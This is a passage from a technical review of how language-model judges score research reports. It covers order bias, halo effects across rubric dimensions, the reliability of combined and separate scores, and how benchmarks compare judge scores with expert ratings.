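Shuffling and averaging works for ranking the proposals, because each one is judged in the same mix of contexts and a better one always has a higher chance of acceptance. It can still give a false difference between two groups of proposals. Suppose both proposals in group A have a quality of 0 and the two in group B have −2 and +2, so the groups are equal on average. If the context adds 1 to the log odds, the judge accepts each proposal in group A 73% of the time. It accepts the two in group B 27% and 95% of the time, an average of 61%. More batches only make this false difference look more certain. Li and Ding avoid the problem by fitting the model and comparing the estimated qualities. Judging each text in a separate call also removes the influence of earlier verdicts.

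Position within a report is different because it can matter to readers. A wrong figure in the summary may mislead more people than the same figure in an appendix, and averaging over positions would erase a justified difference in scores. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect of position and have experts score some of the same copies. The effect is bias only if the judge's deductions depend on position in a way that the experts' deductions don't.

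Removing an order effect doesn't guarantee better agreement with people. A constant preference, like constant severity, doesn't affect the correlation with human scores, and the judge's other errors remain. Balancing the order of the score descriptions significantly improved this correlation in eight of Xu and colleagues' 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong preference. Balancing the order of the dimensions helped in six of the 12.

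The judge least affected by order isn't necessarily the most accurate. On the creative texts, Kimi-K2.6 reversed its verdict least often when the order was swapped but matched 55.9% of the human preferences, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict on most pairs and matched 58.4%. Chen and colleagues averaged accuracy over both orders, so a reversed pair counts as half right. Excluding each judge's reversed pairs raises the match rate to about 72% for DeepSeek and 57% for Kimi. For DeepSeek, the same verdict in both orders is therefore a useful sign of confidence, and a reversal is better treated as a tie than as a win for either text.

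## Whether the judge scores the dimensions separately

A judge that gives a report four scores may be reporting one overall impression four times. Measurement specialists call this halo, meaning that a judge's scores on different dimensions correlate more strongly than the real qualities of the texts explain. Halo matters most to people who want to improve a system, because they may rewrite sentences in response to a low readability score that mostly reflects how the judge rated the analysis.

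Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. Supervisors had rated employees on traits such as intelligence, industry and technical skill, and the ratings correlated so highly and so evenly that Thorndike doubted the supervisors had judged the traits separately. They seemed to form a general opinion of each person and let it influence every rating.

Judges are prone to the same error with research reports because the dimensions overlap. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), the instruction-following criteria in DeepResearch Bench include answering the question directly. A report that ignores half of the question therefore deserves low scores for both instruction following and comprehensiveness. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a research agent, reports that evaluators can't fully separate the dimensions in practice, although its evaluators had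 instructions to consider only the criteria of the dimension they were scoring.

### Correlated scores and correlated qualities

A judge's scores on different dimensions are often highly correlated. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chat questions. Four judge models, all now several generations old, compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because five scores that agree so closely contain little more information than one.

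However, answers that are good on one dimension tend to be good on others. A careful writer usually gets more facts right and leaves fewer gaps. Some of the correlation between scores therefore reflects real differences in the quality of the answers, but the scores alone don't show how much.

Human scores can correlate just as strongly. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English, that 80 trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects. They kept only the 12 raters who scored consistently on every aspect and corrected for differences in severity. The resulting overall scores correlated at 0.993 with the scores for language complexity, 0.982 with those for logicality and 0.976 with those for willingness to communicate. These correlations may still include some halo effect, because the raters had to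 give the overall score first. If that score influenced all of them in the same way, averaging wouldn't remove the effect.

Comparing judges and people on the same texts seems to solve the problem, since the real correlation between the dimensions is then the same for both. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison on the SummEval news summaries. GPT-3.5's scores for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency mostly correlated with each other more strongly than the human scores did.

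Noise lowers the correlations between scores, and some scorers are noisier than others. Suppose two qualities have a true correlation of 0.8. If each score has a reliability of 0.67 and the errors are independent, the observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.67, or about 0.53. With a reliability of 0.95, it is 0.76. A very consistent model judge can therefore show higher correlations than a human grader even if the judge has no halo effect.

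### Correlations left over after quality and severity

A study with several judges can separate much of the halo from real correlation between the dimensions. If the correlation came only from the reports' qualities, judge A's insight scores would correlate about as strongly with judge B's readability scores as with judge A's own readability scores, provided the two judges are equally reliable. If the correlation is, say, 0.53 between judges and 0.80 within a judge, the difference must come from opinions that one judge applies to both dimensions and the other doesn't share.

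Sunkavalli measured the same thing with the many-facet Rasch model described earlier. A residual is the score minus the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give two essays 120 points on each of the five competencies, but the judge gives one essay 160 on all five and the other 80 on all five. The residuals for the five competencies then rise and fall together, and their average correlation over the ten pairs of competencies is the measure of halo.

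On the Brazilian essays, this measure averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges. It ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The ordinary correlations between the same judges' competency scores were between 0.48 and 0.79, and Sunkavalli attributes most of this correlation to real differences in writing ability.

Neither method detects halo that all judges share. If a confident tone raises every judge's scores on all dimensions, the Rasch model's estimate of the essay's quality rises too. The model also assumes that each essay has a single underlying level of quality. If good grammar and good vocabulary are correlated for reasons unrelated to the rest of the essay, some of that real correlation stays in the residuals and looks like halo.

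### Judges and trained raters on the same essays

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli planned to compare the judges' halo with that of trained raters. The Brazilian essays have no identified raters, so the human figures came from two sets of English essays, sets 7 and 8, with two trained raters each. The raters' halo was close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, and the overall baseline was 0.148. The judges' average exceeded that baseline by 0.116, just over the planned threshold of 0.10, and five of the 12 judges passed that threshold individually. On this evidence, the judges had at least as much halo as trained raters.

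This comparison had obvious weaknesses. The judges had scored five competencies in Portuguese, while the people had scored different traits in English, and the human baseline averaged two very different values. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, which took 7,700 more calls, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set. The result reversed:

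| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Brazilian essays, people on English essays | 0.15–0.49, average 0.264 | 0.00–0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Both on English set 7 | 0.07–0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on English set 8 | 0.27–0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On set 7, no judge had more halo than either person. On set 8, only Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B had more halo than the less halo-prone person, and both had less than the other person.

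The human raters' scores were the same in both comparisons, yet their halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, probably because of how the model estimates quality. With only two raters, each person's impression makes up half of the estimate, so little of that impression remains in the residuals. When 11 judges are added, their scores mostly determine the estimate, and an opinion that both people share but the judges don't counts as human halo. This would favor the judges, so the reversal isn't good evidence that judges have less halo than people.

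Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The second comparison was unplanned, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that it might not have been run if the first test had failed. A fairer test would estimate each text's quality from a third group's scores, or give people and judges equal weight in the estimate. Halo values cannot be compared between studies that use different rubrics or groups of raters.

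### Planting a flaw in one dimension

Researchers can test for halo without a statistical model of text quality by damaging one quality of a text, leaving the others alone, and checking which scores fall. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge that also apply here. The verdict must change after a small edit that alters the quality in question, and it must stay the same after an edit that doesn't.

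Hu and colleagues ran the most detailed version of this experiment. They took 1,000 short texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and had GPT-4 introduce 18 kinds of flaws, each aimed at one quality. Forty people annotated a sample to check which qualities each flaw should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 qualities. Its scores fell by these amounts for two of the flaws:

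| Score | Spelling mistakes | Conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Fluency | 3.27 | 2.80 |
| Coherence | 1.16 | 2.91 |
| Non-contradiction of the source | 1.22 | 3.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.61 | 2.52 |

Spelling mistakes should lower grammaticality and fluency, and those scores fell most. The smaller drop in coherence is a halo effect. The conflicting facts show this effect much more clearly. A summary that contradicts its source can be perfectly grammatical, but grammaticality scores fell about three-quarters as far as non-contradiction scores.

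The judge also underreacted when a score should have changed. Deleting a sentence from a summary lowered its informativeness score by only 0.11. Because the other scores didn't move, a test that checks only for unwanted changes would rate this judge well.

More detailed definitions of the qualities didn't solve the problem, and telling the judge to use only the given criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 detected more of the intended flaws than GPT-3.5, but those flaws also affected more of its unrelated scores. These models are outdated and the texts were at most a few hundred words long, so the effects could be much larger or smaller for current judges of research reports.

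*RubricAtlas* (2026) applies part of the method to research reports. After the researchers deleted material relevant to one rubric question, the score for that question fell in 20 of 27 cases with one judge and in 22 of 27 with another. Current judges can therefore miss even a deletion in about a quarter of cases. The test also needs a control. When one of the judges scored the unchanged reports again, its scores fell by 2.5 points, which would have looked like an effect of the deletions without that comparison.

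For research reports, experts should score the damaged copies too, because some flaws legitimately affect several dimensions. Suppose a team shuffles the paragraphs in 40 reports to damage readability. In this invented result, all drops are relative to an unchanged copy:

| Dimension | Judge's drop | Experts' drop | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Comprehensiveness | 5 | 0 | 5 |
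| Insight | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Instruction following | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The experts lower their insight scores slightly, since an argument in the wrong order is harder to follow. The judge lowers its insight score by 4 points more than the experts do, and that difference is halo. So is its extra 5-point drop on comprehensiveness, because the shuffled report still covers everything it did before. Unlike the residual correlations, this test can detect halo that all judges share. But it covers only the kinds of flaws that the team plants, and it is harder to damage insight without affecting the other dimensions than it is to damage readability alone.

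### Scoring the dimensions together or in separate calls

The simplest remedy for halo is to have the judge score one dimension per call, so that its earlier scores aren't in its context. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Brazilian essays with the six cheapest judges, which took 3,750 calls. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The experiment was exploratory and small, but it compared the same judges on the same essays, so differences between rubrics or raters can't explain the result.

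Part of the drop may come from noise that the scores in a single call share. If a judge happens to score high on one run, all the scores from that call are too high. In separate calls, this noise affects each dimension independently. The remaining 0.16 suggests that a judge forms a similar general impression each time it reads the essay.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how often joint scoring changes individual verdicts. The researchers had open-weight judges assess each criterion alone and then all criteria together. They also tried smaller sets of criteria, different orders, and irrelevant criteria borrowed from other texts. An ideal judge would give the same verdict every time. Qwen3-32B's separate and joint verdicts matched this often:

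| Dataset | Scale | Matching verdicts | Texts with all verdicts matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Yes or no | 88.7% | 36% |
| ResearchQA (scientific answers) | 0–4 | 72.0% | 25% |
| FLASK (general instructions) | 1–5 | 70.1% | 41% |

The two HealthBench figures are consistent with each other. The tests used up to ten criteria per text, and if each verdict has an 11% chance of changing, only about 30% of texts with ten criteria would keep all ten verdicts. Noise explains little of the change, since the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request.

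The researchers then trained the judges to give the same verdicts when scoring the dimensions together as when scoring them separately. For Qwen3-32B, the share of matching verdicts rose to 88.0% on ResearchQA and stayed about the same on HealthBench. A higher share of matching verdicts doesn't prove that the separate verdicts are right.

Long rubrics may be especially vulnerable to interference between dimensions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, warns that every added dimension creates more opportunities for it. Going from four dimensions to ten raises the number of pairs that could interfere from six to 45.

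Joint scoring may still be accurate enough for some purposes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly compares language models with decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. It tested three fast, inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels, first one criterion at a time and then whole rubrics at once. The paper reached the same conclusions in both modes, and in each mode a decision model did significantly worse than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

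This result doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's. Accuracy on single criteria depends on how large the errors are, while halo depends on whether the errors on different dimensions go in the same direction. A judge can be equally accurate on each dimension in both modes and still show more halo in one mode than in the other.

Rankings of systems may not change much either. When Feuer and colleagues had the judge score criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably but the order of the models stayed the same. So a leaderboard that publishes only a total can probably score all the dimensions in one call, while a team that wants to know where its system is weak should score them separately.

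Rao and Callison-Burch note that separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria but raise the cost by a much smaller factor. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) already scores research reports one dimension at a time and tells the judge to avoid overlap with the others. Comparing joint and separate calls on such reports would show whether Sunkavalli's improvement holds for texts many times as long as an essay.

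### The reliability of a combined score

Halo also affects the total score, because averaging dimensions reduces error only if their errors differ. To calculate the effect, researchers replace each variance component with a covariance matrix, a table with each dimension's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. A covariance is the correlation between two dimensions multiplied by their standard deviations.

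The estimates come from the same data as before. Instead of squaring each report's distance from the average, researchers multiply its distance on one dimension by its distance on the other. With two judges and two runs, as in the earlier example with three reports, the covariance between the reports' real qualities is:

C(report) = (mean product for reports − mean product for judge × report)/4

The error matrix for J judges with R runs each also follows the earlier pattern:

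error matrix = matrix(judge × report)/J + matrix(run)/(J × R)

This is the error for ranking reports on the same task. If the judge scores each dimension in a separate call, the covariances in the run matrix should be close to zero, because the random noise in one call is independent of the noise in another.

For a total with weights w1 and w2, the variance is:

V(total) = w1² × V1 + w2² × V2 + 2 × w1 × w2 × C12

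Applying this formula to the matrix of real differences gives the true variance of the total, and applying it to the error matrix gives the error variance. These two variances determine the reliability as before.

Suppose comprehensiveness and insight each have a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, and their true correlation is 0.8. Each dimension alone has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. With equal weights of 0.5, the true variance of the average is:

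0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.90

If the errors are independent, the error variance of the average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the reliability rises to 0.90/1.15 = 0.78. If the errors also correlate at 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The error variance is then 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.45, and the reliability is 0.90/1.35 = 0.67, no higher than that of one score alone.

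Changing the weights would not help in the second case, because the errors have exactly the same pattern as the real differences. If the errors correlated perfectly, the average would have a reliability of 0.64, slightly less than either dimension alone. Adding a second judge with independent errors would help more than adding a second dimension, because it would halve the error variance of the average from 0.45 to 0.225 and raise the reliability from 0.67 to 0.80.

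A common statistic gives the opposite impression. Cronbach's alpha extends KR-20 to scores with more than two values, and researchers often calculate it across dimensions. For two dimensions with equal variance, it is the Spearman–Brown formula applied to their observed correlation:

| | Observed correlation | Cronbach's alpha | Actual reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
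| Errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Alpha rises because it counts everything the two scores share as real quality, including shared errors. In Zhu's experiment with short answers, errors that clustered within answers raised KR-20 in the same way. A high alpha across dimensions is therefore not evidence that a total is reliable, and it may even result from halo. Estimating the error covariances requires a study with several judges.

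#### Where the weights come from

In DeepResearch Bench, the judge sets the weights of the dimensions for each task, so the weights are another possible source of variation. An example report in *DeepResearch RewardBench* scored 45.23 for comprehensiveness and 51.12 for insight. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from comprehensiveness to insight would raise its weighted average by about 0.6 points. Such a shift could reverse the ranking of two reports with opposite strengths, even if their dimension scores stayed the same. Averaging the weights over several attempts, as the benchmark does, reduces this risk, and fixing them before the study removes it.

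Asking the judge for an overall verdict leaves the weight of each dimension unknown. Feuer and colleagues tested how well the five criterion scores explained each judge's overall verdict, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The scores explained about 74% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini but only 29% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, and 10–13% without it. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise, but these judges' overall verdicts were not just summaries of the five scores. Calculating the total from the dimension scores at least makes it clear what counted.

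### When to report a dimension separately

In 2008, Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, proposed a rule for deciding whether to report a separate score for part of an exam. The score for that part must predict its own true value better than the total score does. Otherwise, the total is the better guide to how well someone did on that part.

The test compares two squared correlations. The squared correlation between a dimension's score and its own true value is simply the reliability of that score. For the total, it is:

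C(true dimension, true total)² / (V(true dimension) × V(observed total))

In the example, true insight has a variance of 1, and its covariance with the true average is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. With independent errors, the observed average has a variance of 1.15, so its squared correlation with true insight is 0.81/1.15 = 0.70. For the insight score alone, the figure is 0.67. The average predicts a report's true insight better than the insight score does because comprehensiveness is strongly correlated with insight and averaging the two scores cancels some of the noise.

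| | Insight score | Total score | Report insight separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, independent errors | 0.67 | 0.70 | No |
| Two judges, independent errors | 0.80 | 0.79 | Yes, barely |
| One judge, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.60 | Yes |

Adding a second judge reverses the first decision, and so would a lower true correlation between the two qualities. With one judge and independent errors, the insight score would be the better choice if that correlation were below about 0.72. Separate scores can therefore be justified even with a fairly noisy judge if the dimensions are distinct enough.

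In the last row, halo seems to make the separate score more worthwhile because the shared errors have made the total worse. The insight score is no better than before. Shared errors also cancel when someone subtracts one dimension from the other, so the difference between a report's two scores has a reliability of 0.67 with correlated errors, compared with 0.29 with independent ones.

If the judges can't tell the dimensions apart and all let comprehensiveness influence their insight scores, a study will overestimate the true correlation between the two. Suppose the estimate is 0.95 instead of 0.8. With independent errors, the total would then reach 0.78 and the insight score 0.67, so the insight score would correctly fail the test for being reported separately. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the "true" insight score is only the average score that acceptable judges would give,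 which may not reflect what experts mean by insight.

#### The same comparison with human scores

Bannò and colleagues made a similar comparison with human scores in place of the estimated true values. They asked each model for an overall score and, in separate calls, for a score on each of the ten aspects. The rank correlations with the 12 raters' combined score for each aspect were:

| Scorer | Complexity: own score / overall score | Logicality: own / overall | Willingness to communicate: own / overall |
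|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| One human rater | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted the human scores for all three aspects better than its own aspect scores did. The same was true of a single human rater. For the other two models, the separate scores for complexity and logicality predicted at least as well as the overall score, so the result depends on the judge. None of these models is current. Separate scores also had little to add in this comparison, because the human aspect scores were nearly identical to the human overall score.

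The table makes it hard to interpret a high correlation between a judge's dimension scores and human ones. A judge whose complexity scores have a correlation of 0.85 with human scores may be measuring complexity, or only overall essay quality.

#### Strengths and weaknesses within one text

Bannò and colleagues therefore tested whether scorers could identify which aspects of an essay were unusually good or bad compared with the rest. They put all ten aspects on the same scale by subtracting each aspect's average and dividing by its standard deviation, then compared each aspect with the average of all ten for the same essay. An aspect counted as a weakness if it was at least one standard deviation of these differences below that average, and as a strength if it was at least as far above. An essay that is excellent in every way has no strengths by this definition, so a general impression of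 quality doesn't help a scorer identify them.

The success score runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged aspects that were right) with recall (the share of real cases found), giving more weight to precision. Flagging every aspect would score about 12.

| Scorer | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
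| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

All the scorers did better than chance, but none did well. Their scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Bannò and colleagues chose the best cutoff for each aspect on the same essays used for testing. The average of two human raters beat every model overall. The differences between the models and a single person are small for a sample of 140 essays.

Putting the dimensions on the same scale matters because a judge can be harsher on some than on others. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that models often scored grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. Without a correction, such a judge would report weak grammar for almost every writer. Similarly, a judge that was especially harsh on insight would report weak insight for almost every research report.

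Kucia and colleagues also found that models agreed with people less on separate traits than on overall scores. The best weighted kappa was 0.60 for an overall score and 0.32 for six traits scored together. The two figures come from different collections of essays, so the number of traits may not explain the gap. For Llama 3.1 70B, longer instructions with full descriptions of the score levels raised kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 on overall scores but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 on the six traits. A rubric that works well for overall scores may therefore work poorly for trait scores, and a team that publishes both should test it on each.

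## Comparing judge scores with expert readers

Model judges can agree with one another and still all misjudge a report, so researchers also need scores from experts who read the same reports. The strength of this evidence depends on how the comparison was designed. In some published comparisons the experts scored reports independently, while in others they only approved scores the judge had already given.

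### Designing the comparison

The sample should cover the whole range of quality that the judge will score. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, mentions a benchmark whose makers checked their judge on only three exam scripts, all of which had passed. A judge that passes everything would have agreed with those results perfectly. The sample also needs several reports per task, because users mostly compare reports on the same task.

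Before tuning the judge, researchers should set aside some tasks for the final test. They can use the remaining tasks to choose the judge model, write the judge instruction and adjust the scale. Splitting by task is safer than splitting by report, since an instruction tuned on one report about battery prices will probably work unusually well on another report on the same topic. The researchers then freeze the judge and run it once on the test reports.

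The experts should score each report without knowing which system wrote it or what score the judge gave it. Human graders tend to move toward a grade they have already seen, according to studies that Nagl cites. At least two experts should score each report independently, because a single score doesn't show how much experts disagree. If a third expert settles large disagreements, the researchers should still keep the first two scores, which they need to estimate reliability.

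The experts and the model judge need the same definitions of the dimensions, the same scale and the same version of the report. Chen and colleagues point out, for example, that the 200 expert-scored reports in DeepResearch Bench are public only as plain text, without tables or figures. If experts read a formatted report and the judge receives plain text, they may disagree about readability simply because the documents differ.

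The number of reports determines how precise the result is. With 45 reports, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.84. With 200 reports, the interval narrows to 0.66–0.79.

Experts sometimes judge quality more reliably by comparing answers than by scoring them. In JudgmentBench, a study that Nagl describes, attorneys assessed legal answers that were deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Their pairwise comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had only 0.15. The levels came from different prompts and differed on all dimensions at once, which makes direct comparison easy. Even so, adding a few blind pairwise comparisons is a low-effort way to check whether the experts' own scores are a usable reference.

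### The limit set by expert disagreement

Even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with noisy expert scores. The highest correlation that researchers can expect to observe is:

highest correlation = √(reliability of expert scores × reliability of judge scores)

Chen and colleagues collected human scores for RealDeepResearch, a set of 640 research reports. Two annotators scored each report, and the average of their scores had a reliability (ICC) of 0.76. A judge that measured the true quality without any error would therefore correlate with this average at √0.76 = 0.87. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.76 for two annotators implies 0.61 for one, and the same formula gives the values for larger groups:

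| Experts per report | Reliability of their average | Limit for an error-free judge | Limit for a judge with a reliability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A judge that correlates at 0.74 with one expert's scores may be as good as the data can show, because the experts' reliability limits the correlation. This limit assumes that the judge and the experts make independent errors. If both overrate long reports, the observed correlation can exceed it. Reliability also has to be estimated on the same kind of comparison as the correlation. Reports on the same task usually differ less than reports on different tasks, so reliability, and therefore the limit, is often lower within a task.

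In a study of law exams from 1968, which Nagl cites, averaging the grades of all 17 professors raised reliability from 0.58 for a single professor to 0.96. Few teams can pay 17 readers to grade a research report, but using three readers instead of one already removes much of the unreliability.

Expert disagreement also makes it easy to overstate how well a judge compares with people. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), reviewers graded 45 solutions to German law cases, with three blind reviews per solution. A single reviewer's grades had a reliability of 0.63, while the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated with the average of the three reviews at 0.76 on human-written solutions. The judge's figure benefits from the comparison with an average, which is more reliable than a single review. A typical reviewer would correlate with the average of three other reviewers at about √(0.63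 × 0.84) = 0.73, where 0.84 is the reliability of that average. On this calculation, the judge performs about as well as one reviewer.

The alternative annotator test removes one reviewer at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining reviewers about as well as the removed reviewer did. If so, the judge can replace that reviewer, and it passes the test if it can replace at least half of the reviewers. Nagl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 could each replace three of five reviewers on human-written solutions, while four other judges failed. But each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 solutions, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of replaceable reviewers ran from 15% to 95%.

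Some expert disagreement is also legitimate. In a Thai bar exam study that Nagl reviews, three examiners interpreted the grading rules differently on points the rules didn't cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. Averaging the experts' scores treats such a minority view as an error, so it's worth asking experts for their reasons when their scores are far apart.

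### Judges on long texts

Chen and colleagues released LongJudgeBench in June 2026 to test judges on long texts. Its 1,966 texts average about 9,250 tokens and come from two sets of research reports and from scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. None were Claude or Gemini models, and several are no longer current.

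Each judge was tested without help, with a rubric alone, with reference material alone, and with both. For most of the datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the same text as the human experts. Accuracy averaged 0.56 over all 32 combinations of judge and setting, and only 12 combinations exceeded 0.60. The best, Qwen3-Max with reference material, averaged 0.67 across the datasets. Its average was raised considerably by its score of 0.83 on the chains of reasoning, where it only had to check a final answer against the correct one. On the two sets of research reports, it scored 0.67 and 0.48.

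#### How ties count

In the accuracy figures, a judge counts as wrong if it gives two reports the same score when the experts' averages differ. Missing scores also count as wrong, for example when a judge refuses to grade a report about criminal law.

Because ties count as errors, 0.50 is a misleading accuracy baseline for judges that score one report at a time. On RealDeepResearch, GPT-4o-mini without a rubric had an accuracy of 0.35, but its rank correlation with the human scores was also 0.35. A coin flip would have an accuracy of 0.50 and a correlation of zero. If the human averages rarely tied, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and its Kendall correlation of 0.29 together imply that about half of the pairs were ties or lacked a valid score. The judge would then have been right on roughly 70% of the rest. Giving half credit for ties would raise its accuracy to about 0.60.

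A team that needs a winner for every pair may prefer the strict rule, because a tie doesn't help it choose. Ties matter less to a team that averages scores over many tasks. Publishing the share of ties next to the accuracy helps in either case.

#### Rubrics and report length

Rubrics raised accuracy on both sets of research reports. The figures below are averages over the eight judges:

| Report set | Accuracy without rubric | Accuracy with rubric | Rank correlation without rubric | Rank correlation with rubric |
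|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| RealDeepResearch | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

On DeepResearch Bench the correlation rose too, so the judges got better at ranking the reports. Some of the jump in accuracy probably comes from fewer ties, because a weighted total over many criteria rarely gives two reports the same score. On RealDeepResearch the correlation hardly changed. Rubrics lowered average accuracy on the content of scientific surveys and on medical reviews.

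With rubrics, all eight judges had an accuracy between 0.69 and 0.72 on DeepResearch Bench, although their results on other datasets differed widely. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge overall, had the highest accuracy of any judge on this dataset when it received both a rubric and reference material. The experts agreed with one another on about 68% of the pairs in this dataset. Most likely, their scores are too noisy to separate good judges from mediocre ones.

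The human scores for RealDeepResearch have other limits. The annotators rated structure, presentation and bias, but didn't check the facts exhaustively. They were probably also reading quickly, since the annotation cost about $2,260, or less than $2 per reading, and the median report was about 9,600 tokens long. Low accuracy on this set therefore isn't entirely due to errors by the judges.

Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without rubrics. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, the surveys and the chains of reasoning. On DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest group, and some judges did better on longer pieces of creative writing. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern. So a team can't use length alone to estimate how accurate a judge will be on the team's reports.

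#### Two reports that the judge overrated

A report on electric fields around a catalyst barely answered the user's question, yet Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. In another case, the user asked how Anthropic had implemented Streamable HTTP, but the report confused this with a different kind of streaming and mainly described that instead. The judge made the same mistake and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

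In both cases, the judge's score was about 3.4 points above the human score. To decide whether a gap like this comes from the particular report, researchers should first subtract the average gap between the judge's scores and the experts' scores. A judge that is 3 points too lenient on everything would produce almost the same gap on a report that answered the question well. Calibration can remove a constant difference, but it can't correct a tendency to give high scores to reports that cover a topic broadly without answering the question.

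### How report benchmarks checked their judges

Developers of report benchmarks often publish more favorable results than LongJudgeBench. Some of these results come from designs that make agreement easy.

*ViDR* showed experts the judge's score and asked whether it was reasonable. Suppose experts accept any score within one point of their own on a five-point scale. If a judge gave every report a 4, experts would approve the score for every report they would rate 3, 4 or 5, even though the judge hadn't distinguished good reports from average ones. High approval can rule out absurd scores, but it can't replace scores that experts give independently.

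Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had three experts score 120 reports and then revised the judge instructions by hand until the judge's scores came close to the experts'. On those same 120 reports, the judge's quality scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference would probably be larger on new reports, because some of the revisions may have fitted quirks of these 120.

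Even without that problem, an average error of 0.72 on a single report isn't small. When the judge later scored four commercial systems, their averages on the five quality criteria all lay between 2.93 and 3.80, so the largest difference among them was only 0.87. A useful baseline would be the error of a judge that gives every report the experts' average score.

Fan and colleagues also asked experts to rank three reports on each of the 120 questions, and the judge produced exactly the same ranking in 61.11% of cases. Three reports can be ordered in six ways, so a random ranking would match about 17% of the time. The judge agreed with the experts on at most 87% of pairs, a figure it would reach only if every wrong ranking had just one pair in the wrong order. This test is better evidence than the first, since the reports came from several models. But the questions were the ones used for tuning,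 so a test on new questions would still be useful.

#### Independent ratings and expert guidance

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, used a stronger design. They collected two independent ratings for each of 45 reports from experts in the report's subject. Five judge models scored the same reports with increasingly detailed instructions. The first version asked for overall quality, the second added dimensions, and the third split these into 101 rubric items. The last version added a subject expert's list of what a good report on the task should contain.

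| Judge instructions | Correlation with experts | Same preference as experts in pairs | Reliability across judges (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 0.63 | 68% | 0.48 |
| With dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.37 |
| With 101 rubric items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.38 |
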